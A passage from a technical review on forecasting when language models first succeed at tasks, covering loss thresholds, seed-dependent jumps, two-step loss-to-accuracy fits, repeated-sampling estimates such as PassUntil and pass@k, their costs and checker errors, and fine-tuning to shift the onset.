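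The flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval also appeared under smoother metrics, although the Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this improvement was not progress on the task. If each of four options is right equally often, a model that always puts full confidence in the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, and one that always gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The score can therefore improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On this view, only scores below 0.75 show ability, and the models reached those only after their loss had passed the threshold.

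Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the plots where emergence had seemed to disappear under the Brier score. They suspect that only the largest model in those plots did better than guessing, although this depends on their assumption about how the earlier researchers scaled the scores.

#### From a threshold to a model size

A known threshold can be turned into a model size. With the amount of training data fixed, Du and colleagues use the standard scaling law

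L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If scores begin to rise at loss η, the smallest model that can succeed has

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Small differences in the threshold η make large differences in the model size needed to reach it. With α = 0.3, for example, the next model must be about ten times as large if reaching η means halving the current model's excess loss over L∞, and about a hundred times as large if it means cutting that excess to a quarter. A current score at the floor is compatible with both values of η.

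Du and colleagues could check their threshold only on their own models. They confirmed the general link between loss and scores on the Pythia and LLaMA families, but the largest Pythia model still scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released the intermediate checkpoints needed to see a threshold. A loss of 2.2 also means something different with another tokenizer or training corpus, so other developers cannot apply that threshold directly to their own models.

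A much simpler experiment does support the idea that abilities appear once loss falls below a threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models of several sizes on an artificial recall problem. The larger models acquired the relevant abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired each ability at nearly the same loss. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at just above 0.1. In one setting, however, the smallest model succeeded at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

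### Identical models on either side of a jump

Models with equal loss don't always have equal ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that training the same model twice can give different scores. Its addition experiment trained models on sums of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The experiment used 200 random seeds at each model size, and runs that differed only in their seed split into two clusters.

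As models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The apparent threshold in a single series of models was largely a change in the probability of success across runs.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. Training one from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further. They did this with 80 different seeds. A tenth of the new training text came from MMLU. Some runs scored close to 0% on MMLU, and others scored 25% or more. The low-scoring runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so part of the gap reflects a failure to use the format rather than a lack of knowledge. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around chance or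 better.

The clusters remained when the researchers measured the models' loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, and when they measured the largest error on any single token in the addition task, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause them. The models' ordinary training loss, however, had a smooth, nearly symmetric distribution with a single peak across 80 seeds. Runs with similar training loss can therefore differ sharply on a task, which limits how precisely any loss threshold can predict when a single run will first succeed.

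Experiments by Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the unlucky runs lack certain patterns in their attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. They took a Pythia checkpoint from just before a jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the jump. In these cases the probability of the right token rose abruptly, so predictability was already lost at the first of Schaeffer and colleagues' four steps, before wrong answers were taken into account.

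Some models are still too small to succeed with any seed. In the addition experiment, no one-layer model, however wide, could handle the longer sums. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but most runs failed until the models were larger still. At sizes in between, a developer who trains one model and sees it fail may conclude that the size is too small when another seed would have succeeded.

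The observed onset can then depend heavily on luck. Suppose a training run has a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of acquiring an ability at four successively larger model sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. The first success has a 10% chance of coming at the smallest size, 27% at the second, 38% at the third and 23% at the largest. Two developers who followed the same recipe with different random seeds would see different onsets about 70% of the time.

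## Mapping training compute to task success

Some researchers forecast task scores by fitting a single curve from training compute to score. Others first predict an intermediate quantity that changes even before scores start to rise, usually the model's loss on the correct answers, and then use it to predict the score.

### From compute directly to a score

In the one-step method, forecasters fit the sigmoid described earlier to existing models' scores and extend it to the next model's compute. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (David Owen, 2024) tested such forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Owen remarks that forecasts are hardest before the steep part of the curve.

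Overall scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, partly because different tasks begin to improve at different scales. Suppose each of twenty tasks jumps from 0 to 100% at a single point, and those points are spread evenly over four tenfold increases in compute. The average then rises by about 25 points with each tenfold increase, and a forecaster can extend the trend as a straight line. But a forecaster can't tell from the average which task will jump next, and questions about first successes are nearly always about one task.

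Adding larger models to a fit may barely improve its forecast if they still score near the floor, as happened with the Delphi models. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a standard sigmoid fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP underestimated this score by 13 percentage points. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOP, a hundred times as much compute, reduced the error only to 12 points, because every model below 10²² FLOP had scored between 0.5% and 2%. With a forecast of about 14%, the developer would still have expected some success but would have badly underestimated the size of the rise.

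A sigmoid can also describe the best scores that models reach with a given amount of compute, rather than typical ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits one to the upper edge of the scores, using about 5,000 existing records of model performance and 2,000 new ones. The upper edge is more useful than the average for predicting first successes, since the first model to succeed will likely have had unusually good training after pretraining. But if even the best models score zero at every level of compute tested, the scores can't determine the slope of the upper edge, or of any other curve.

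### Going through the loss on the answers

The two-step method splits the forecast. It starts by predicting the task loss, which is the model's loss on the benchmark's own reference answers rather than on general text, and then converts that loss into a score. A common choice of formulas is

task loss: ℓ = ℓ∞ + A · C^(−α)

score: s = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(m − ℓ)))

C is training compute, ℓ∞ is the task loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how the rest shrinks as compute grows. In the second formula, m is the task loss at which a model scores 50%, and b is the steepness of the curve. This approach is useful because ℓ usually falls smoothly even while s stays at zero, so researchers can fit the first formula to the losses of small models.

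Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta related training compute to the loss on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, adjusted for the option's length, and then used a sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy. Meta fitted the sigmoid to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more compute. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the forecast spanned four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score on ARC Challenge.

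Researchers have also applied the method to purpose-built model ladders. In one case, they used models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the two larger models took about 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual approximation. The forecasts for MMLU were within 1.3% of the true scores. The average error was 6.9 points on four other tasks, which tended to have noisier scores. Forecasts tended to get worse with fewer ladder models and less compute.

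The models in these fits had already succeeded at the tasks at least once, so the results are less encouraging for predicting a first success than they look. Van Adrichem and colleagues class both the Llama 3 forecast and this kind of ladder as methods that fit only models scoring above chance.

#### When the whole ladder is at the floor

The second formula needs scores that vary. Suppose three models have task losses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, each attempts 256 problems once, and none solves any. Suppose also that the forecaster knows, with no error at all, that the next model's task loss will be 0.8. Two possible curves are:

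| | Loss at which models score 50% (m) | Steepness (b) | Success rate at a loss of 1.0 | Chance of three zero scores | Forecast at a loss of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, steep rise | 0.85 | 40 | 0.25% | 52% | 88% |
| Late, gradual rise | 0.50 | 12 | 0.25% | 41% | 3% |

The earlier models' scores of zero fit both curves almost equally well, yet one curve predicts that the next model will solve most of the problems and the other predicts that it will fail nearly all of them. Even a perfect forecast of the next model's loss would not help choose between the curves, because the relationship between loss and success is unknown.

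Van Adrichem and colleagues ran this experiment with ten Delphi models and GSM8K. They fitted both formulas to the smallest models and forecast the larger ones. The forecast for the largest model was essentially a flat line at zero, which was off by 16 to 24 percentage points depending on how many models they used in the fit. Near-zero scores determine a sigmoid just as poorly when it is a function of loss as when it is a function of compute.

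### Borrowing the second curve: the Delphi forecast

Will Held and the Marin Community, an open project that trains language models, worked around this problem in 2026 by fitting the second curve to other developers' models. They built the Delphi models partly to test such forecasts. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public description of one of these models, a single recipe determines the configuration at every compute budget from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens of text. The team recorded a forecast of its final loss in advance, based on runs with about 300 times less compute, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

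Marin Community forecast scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval in two steps, first predicting an intermediate quantity from training compute and then predicting the score from that quantity. The intermediate quantity was the log-probability of the options for multiple-choice questions, and bits per byte for tasks with written answers. Bits per byte is the model's loss on the reference solution divided by the solution's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently, which was necessary because the second step's curve was fitted to models outside the ladder.

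The Delphi team could make a forecast while its own small models still scored at the floor, because it needed only the trend in loss from them. But the forecast also required outside models that could already do the task. Without those, a forecaster would have only scores of zero to extrapolate from.

#### How well the borrowed curve worked

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the procedure for GSM8K with eleven outside models. Their measurements of bits per byte differed from Held's by only 0.84% on average. With outside models in the fit, the sigmoid from loss to accuracy was well determined. The forecasts were still poor when the fit left out enough of the larger Delphi models, because the predictions of bits per byte became inaccurate.

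Small errors in the predicted loss matter because the 10²³ FLOP model had only just begun to succeed and was close to the steepest part of the sigmoid. On the steep curve in the example above, predicting a loss 0.02 too low turns a true score of 50% into a forecast of 69%. For models still at the floor, the same error would barely change the forecast, so a forecaster who tests the method only on those models will see tiny errors and may trust it too much.

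How quickly the loss forecast gets worse depends on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi, fitting them to 81 runs with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and testing them on seven larger runs. The loss is measured on Paloma, a collection of general text, and the errors are in nats, the usual units of loss.

- The Delphi team's earlier forecast was off by 0.018 on average.
- A standard formula in model size and training data, fitted to the 81 runs, was off by 0.149.
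- The same formula, corrected by a pretrained model for tabular data called TabPFN, was off by only 0.009.

Even with this correction, the error was 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. The error of the most accurate method on average was thus about five times as large at 10²³ as at 10²². Loss on general text may not behave like loss on GSM8K solutions, but a similar increase in error would distort a score forecast most where the second curve is steep.

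The method also works less well outside a purpose-built ladder. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the first step on four families of released models trained further to follow instructions. For three of the families, the fitted value of ℓ∞ fell to zero, the lowest value they allowed, which means the few available models were not enough to determine it.

A more basic limitation is that outside models can supply the second curve only for abilities that some available model already has. A smaller developer can reasonably borrow that curve to predict when its own models will catch up on school mathematics. But van Adrichem and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that stronger reference models exist for a developer training beyond the scale of every public model. For example, a developer can't borrow a curve for a kind of cyberattack that no model has carried out.

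### Leaving out the intermediate loss

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-step method is less accurate because the errors of the two fits compound. They go directly from compute to accuracy Q with the exponential form introduced earlier:

−ln Q = A / C^α

This law has only two constants per benchmark, and it extrapolated better than the two-step method on their own training runs. They trained models at 48 compute budgets and fitted the law to the runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

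The formula falls to zero for very small models, so multiple-choice scores need adjusting before it can apply. Krajewski and colleagues subtract the chance score and rescale what is left, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. For each benchmark, they train ten tiny models with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and use their average score as the chance score. They do this instead of assuming exactly one in four because models without the relevant ability can still pick some options more often than others.

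Compute alone doesn't determine a model's score, because a developer can spend the same compute training a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Krajewski and colleagues therefore replace A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They tested this version on runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and on runs with an unusually high 160 tokens per parameter, and its average error was 1.8 percentage points. A forecast of onset based on compute alone assumes that the developer will keep the same balance between model size and data.

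Average errors of about two points can be too large to predict an onset, because the same error matters more when the score is low. On LBPP, a programming benchmark, the direct law had one of its smaller errors, 1.5 points. But the models solved only about one problem in nine, so the error relative to their actual scores was 13%, the largest of the twelve benchmarks. If the true score were 1%, a prediction within 1.5 points of it could be anywhere from 0% to 2.5%.

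Krajewski and colleagues did not test the law when every model scores near chance. They exclude near-chance runs, so they would have no data to fit.

### Proxy metrics from reference solutions

Another approach is to find a better intermediate quantity than average loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's worked solution and record its predictions of what comes next at each point. A model that can't solve a problem unaided may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the preceding steps. A single pass through the solution yields hundreds of these measurements, whereas an ordinary test would record one failure.

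Patel and colleagues calculate ten statistics at each token. These include the loss on the expert's token, whether that token was among the model's top predictions, and the highest probability the model gave to any wrong token. They average each statistic in eight ways, some giving more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model's predictions were uncertain. This produces 80 proxy metrics for each model and task.

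The metrics were tested by ranking 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predicted order matched the true order exactly.

| Basis of the ranking | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

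Patel and colleagues chose the metrics and their weights using four of the benchmarks and tested the rankings on the other two. The large improvement over general loss suggests that averaging over all tokens discards much of the relevant information. But the rankings only compare models with each other, and the top-ranked model may still fail every problem.

Patel and colleagues also forecast later scores in a training run. Their proxies followed smooth power laws during training, and extrapolating accuracy from them across an 18-fold increase in compute had about half the error of existing methods. This is closer to predicting a first success, but it still requires a curve relating the proxy to accuracy, which cannot be fitted if all the accuracy scores are zero.

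Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether a simple proxy, a model's loss on reference solutions, could rank models that rarely succeed. They used seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on part of Humanity's Last Exam. They established the true order with at least a thousand attempts per problem, then compared it with the order predicted by loss. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the loss ranking scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam.

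These models came from different families, which makes them harder to compare than models within a ladder, and their true scores were very close together. The proxy was also plain loss, the kind of measure that Patel and colleagues set out to improve on. Still, loss on the answers could not put the nearly failing models in order on Humanity's Last Exam, which is a reason not to treat it as a reliable gauge of how near a model is to success.

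### A predictor trained on past training runs

All the methods above assume a formula for the curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead train a small neural network to continue curves. The network's training data come from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks throughout training. This makes 9,504 curves, one for each task in each run.

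The network receives a run's accuracy so far on one task, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts the accuracy after a given amount of additional compute. The individual probabilities let it use changes that cancel out in the average loss.

Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to the loss. The logistic curves had an advantage, since Hu, Pan and colleagues gave them the true future loss. The new runs included text collections, model families and model sizes absent from the network's training data, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The network was also more accurate than a version given only past accuracies, so the token probabilities improved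 its predictions.

However, this test is much easier than predicting a new model's first success. It extends a run that has already begun, and the full run uses at most five times as much compute as its first fifth. The scores also changed little. On the ten main benchmarks, ignoring the run and always predicting the task's average score from the training data would have been off by only 2.4 to 8.8 points. On MMLU, this guess was off by 3.9 points, the logistic curve by 3.6, and the network by 2.0. Large jumps from chance to near-perfect scores must therefore have been rare or absent.

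The reported averages do not separate out runs whose accuracy was still at the floor when the forecast began. A network could do well on most of those runs by always predicting "no change". A more useful test would keep only runs whose accuracy stayed flat for the first fifth, and compare forecasts for those that later rose with forecasts for those that did not. Past accuracies would look the same in both groups, so the network could tell them apart only by using the token probabilities.

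## Measuring very small success rates by repeated attempts

A model that scores zero with one attempt per problem may score slightly above zero with thousands. Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they calculate, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Hu and colleagues used this variation to re-examine four small public models on two BIG-Bench tasks, naming a film from a row of emojis and working out dates. Both tasks are very hard for models of that size, but with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, the models solved most problems at least once.

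### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu and colleagues turned this into a measuring method called PassUntil. The tester checks each answer as the model produces it and stops once r answers have passed. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Harder problems therefore get more attempts. To avoid sampling forever, the researchers stopped after 100,000 attempts on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval, so success rates far below 1 in 100,000 still usually come out as zero.

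The estimate r/K is the success rate that makes the observed attempts most probable, but it is imprecise when r is small, and Hu and colleagues set r to only 1 or 2. For rare successes, 90% of estimates fall within these ranges:

| Successes before stopping (r) | Estimate divided by true rate | Average attempts at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 to 19 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.42 to 5.6 | 200,000 |
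| 10 | 0.64 to 1.8 | 1 million |

The estimates are also too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a large overestimate. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate about nine times the true rate. Stopping at the second success (r = 2) lowers the average to about twice the true rate, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead of r/K, where K is the number of attempts, removes the bias.

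### From small rates to a forecast

To forecast a larger model, the tester needs a curve through the small rates. Hu and colleagues use the exponential form described earlier, in which N is model size, and take logarithms twice:

p = exp(−cN^(−α)), so ln(−ln p) = ln c − α ln N

A plot of ln(−ln p) against ln N is therefore a straight line, and two measured rates are enough to draw it.

In repeated attempts at one HumanEval problem, Hu and colleagues' three smallest models never succeeded, while the models with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. In an ordinary test with one attempt each, all six would almost certainly have scored zero. A line through the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion results implies a success rate of about 1.8% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters and about 1 in 17,000 for the 0.2-billion model, which is low enough that it could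 easily have escaped detection.

The full experiment used two series of seven models each, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. One series was trained on computer code alone and the other on code and ordinary text. Some of the smaller models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000. The researchers fitted the formula to the six smaller models in a series and predicted the success rate of the largest. They did this first with the average rate on each test, then by fitting each problem separately.

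| Test | Training text | Measured rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is the first row, where the forecast by problem differed from the measured rate by only 0.05% of its value. The closeness must be partly luck, since the same method was 19% too high on Emoji Movie. The extrapolation was also short, as the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.5 times its training compute. Still, the method forecast a rate of roughly 0.3% on a task where an ordinary test would show zero, which is a real advance on fitting a curve to the zeros.

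The formula did not work on the eight BIG-Bench tasks about unfamiliar patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, and the researchers left those tasks for later work.

### GPT-4's registered forecast

OpenAI had already made a similar forecast for a much larger model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval that the company registered before training ended. They came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate over a set of problems, using the formula

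−mean(ln p) = a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute and a and b are fitted constants.

Averaging the logarithms of success rates gives hard problems much more influence than averaging the rates themselves. Suppose a model solves nine problems half the time and a tenth problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its average success rate is 45%. If the rate on the tenth problem falls to 1 in 100,000, the average hardly changes, but the mean logarithm falls from −1.54 to −1.78. If the rate falls to zero, the mean logarithm becomes minus infinity, and the formula no longer works.

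OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says that the forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as good, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

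This is strong evidence that measurable success rates can support forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute. It does not show that anyone can forecast a first success from failures alone, because the selection rule excluded those cases. OpenAI suggests that the formula holds for every HumanEval problem but says that very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The report also describes a trend that reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better.

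### How success grows with the number of attempts

Testers often report the results of repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over the problems in a test. For a single problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports how pass@k grows for k up to 10,000. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of the CodeContests programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57%.

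For most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of pass@k fell roughly as a power of k, although on any one problem it should fall exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes the difference to variation in success rates between problems. Suppose a test has three problems, with success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A hundred attempts at each problem will almost certainly solve the first and give a pass@k of 37%. Ten thousand attempts will almost certainly solve the second as well and raise it to 70%. The average rises slowly because, once the easier problems are solved, further gains come from harder ones that take many more attempts.

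The paper proves that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The converse also holds under mild conditions. The growth of pass@k at large k therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, many of which will show no successes in a short test.

#### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a straight line to the first few values of log pass@k works badly. All the values come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also not hold yet at small k. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and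 choose the one that makes the observed counts most probable.

They also use each new attempt on the problem that looks hardest and has had the fewest tries. Their theory for a simpler estimator suggests that the problems most worth sampling when predicting pass@k have success rates near 1/(2k). With 10,000 attempts in total, their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results from 10,000 attempts on every problem.

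The method doesn't help when a test produces no successes, for the same reason that zeros alone can't determine a sigmoid. It also assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover a user who learns from each failure and changes the prompt.

#### Predicting larger models

Repeated attempts with a small model might also help predict how a larger one will perform. Brown and colleagues found that, within a model family, the curves of pass@k against the logarithm of k had similar shapes and were mainly shifted sideways. If each step up in size cut the attempts needed tenfold, a small model's score with 1,000 attempts would match the single-attempt score of a model three steps larger. Brown and colleagues did not test such forecasts, and forecasters would have to estimate the size of the shift from models that sometimes succeed.

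The 2025 study of GSM8K by Schaeffer and colleagues did test whether more attempts make larger models easier to predict. For each k, they fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

With one attempt, E was about 2, so the fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of about 14% however much compute went into training. With 100 attempts (k = 100), E was almost zero and the plateau disappeared. More attempts made the small models' abilities easier to see, but they did not extend the range of the forecasts. The limit was about a hundredfold increase in compute with either one attempt or 100, and it fell to about thirtyfold with 10,000.

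### The cost of measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000

At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 100,000 attempts on average to see one success and a million to see ten. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than this, the tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a success. The table gives the cost for a single problem.

| Type of attempt | Cost of one | 100,000 attempts | 300,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
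|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics question, 12-billion-parameter model | $0.0001 | $11 | $33 | $110 |
| Software repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | $0.0072 | $720 | $2,200 | $7,200 |
| Software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.17 | $17,000 | $51,000 | $170,000 |
| Long agent run (assumed price) | $2,000 | $200 million | $600 million | $2 billion |

The first row uses Schaeffer and colleagues' timings for the largest Pythia model and the lowest rental price they quote, $1.39 an hour for an A100 chip. The next two use Brown and colleagues' 2024 prices for SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software that a model fixes using tools. Prices have changed since, but no likely discount would make the attempts in the last row affordable. A tester with a million dollars could pay for 500 agent runs at $2,000 each. If all of them failed, the tester could conclude only that the success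 rate was probably below 0.6%.

When a study covers many problems and models, costs grow quickly even if each question is cheap. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that their GSM8K sampling took more than 81,000 chip-hours and $112,000. This estimate seems about ten times too high, because it is based on 320,000 attempts per problem, while the minimum stated in the text is 32,000. At 32,000 attempts, the cost would be about $11,000, which is still a lot for 128 school mathematics problems.

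A tester who only needs the average success rate over a test can split the attempts among its problems. If that rate were 1 in 100,000, a thousand attempts at each of 100 problems would give one success on average. But that success would most likely come from one of the easiest problems and would be little evidence about the others.

Other techniques are meant to avoid brute-force sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often randomly drawn inputs make a model produce a given output, when that output is too rare for ordinary sampling to find. The best method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the output and then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. It beat ordinary sampling, but this was shown only in small transformers and for single outputs that are easy to specify, which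 is very different from an agent completing a project. For tasks that come with worked solutions, giving the model part of the solution as a hint is an option that takes less compute.

### When a count of successes misleads

At very low success rates, lucky guesses can outnumber real solutions. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a hundred times as often as a model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000. Hu and colleagues had this problem with Emoji Movie, where an answer counted as correct if it contained the film's title. Some titles are common words, such as "It", and small models produced them about as often as large ones. The researchers removed 9 of the 50 films for this reason, along with three date questions that already contained the answer. They also limit PassUntil to tasks on which guessing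 scores zero, which rules out multiple choice.

Reading the successful answers can help separate skill from luck. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 correct GSM8K answers from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and found that more than 90% of it was sound, even on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time. But a 10% success rate is ten thousand times as high as 1 in 100,000, so the result may not hold for much rarer successes.

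Faulty checkers can make a very small success rate look too high or too low. If a model's true success rate is 1 in 100,000 and the checker wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 bad answers, 100,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes and one real one. A checker that rejects correct answers can make a model appear never to succeed. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the supplied tests rejected solutions listed as correct. In GSM8K, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was marked wrong on all 10,000 attempts for only one problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

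Many tasks have no automatic checker, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would need almost 17,000 hours to mark 100,000 research plans. Common automatic ways of picking the best answer do not solve this problem. On MATH, the smaller Llama 3 model's pass@k rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, which rejects rare correct answers, and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. Over the same range, the biggest improvement in the accuracy of the selected answers was only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

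The success rate may be zero, or too low to distinguish from zero with any practical number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce any answer. But if an answer needs 100 particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 50,000, the probability that one attempt succeeds is about 10^(−470). Kazdan and colleagues' method assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so it always predicts that enough attempts will solve the whole test.

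Brown and colleagues found that none of the eight models in the Pythia family solved a single CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Those failures put the success rate on any one problem below about 0.03%, but they can't show whether a larger Pythia model would succeed or whether the family would need different training data. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

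## Making the task easier: fine-tuning and hints

Repeated attempts are of little use when a model's success rate is effectively zero, or when a single attempt costs thousands of dollars. A forecaster can instead make the task easier until weak models that fail the original succeed at some version of it, then use the results to forecast success on the original. Researchers have built two methods on this idea, one using fine-tuning and the other using hints. Both methods assume that a given amount of help raises scores in the same way as some fixed increase in scale.

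### Fine-tuning moves the onset

Snell and colleagues tested the first method on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model scored little better than random guessing on all four throughout its training, while the two larger models scored above that level by the end of theirs. The researchers fitted their formulas to checkpoints of the smallest model and used the larger models to find the true onset.

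Even after the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on questions from a benchmark, scores stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a threshold. But fine-tuning moved the threshold to a higher loss, which weaker models could reach, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. Checkpoints with the same pretraining loss also scored about the same after fine-tuning, whatever their size, so the researchers could use many checkpoints from one training run instead of training many models.

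Their formula is the elbow-shaped one from the first section, except that the onset E now depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

As before, L is pretraining loss, A is steepness and B is the floor, while k, α and C describe how fine-tuning moves the onset. An optional constant raises the floor for fine-tuned models, which can gain a few points by learning which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

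Snell and colleagues fit all the constants together, then set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt, which is five for MMLU. This treats prompting with five examples as the limiting case of fine-tuning on five. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the exact choice of D hardly affected the predictions as long as it stayed small.

The extrapolation is long, because the smallest fine-tuning sets that raised the small model above floor performance often contained a few hundred examples. In the invented example below, three versions of the formula give exactly the same onset at 400 and 6,400 examples.

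| Exponent α | Onset with 6,400 examples | With 1,600 | With 400 | Predicted onset with 5 in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.16 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 2.34 | 2.16 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 2.33 | 2.16 | 1.97 |

At 1,600 examples the three curves differ by less than 0.04 nats, yet their predictions for the prompted model differ by almost half a nat. For comparison, loss fell by only a quarter of a nat between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The smallest fine-tuning sets are therefore valuable, because they are closest to the prompted case. When Snell and colleagues left out the two smallest sets for CoLA, their error rose from 0.06 to 0.63 nats, but on GSM8K they could leave out the three smallest without making their predictions worse.

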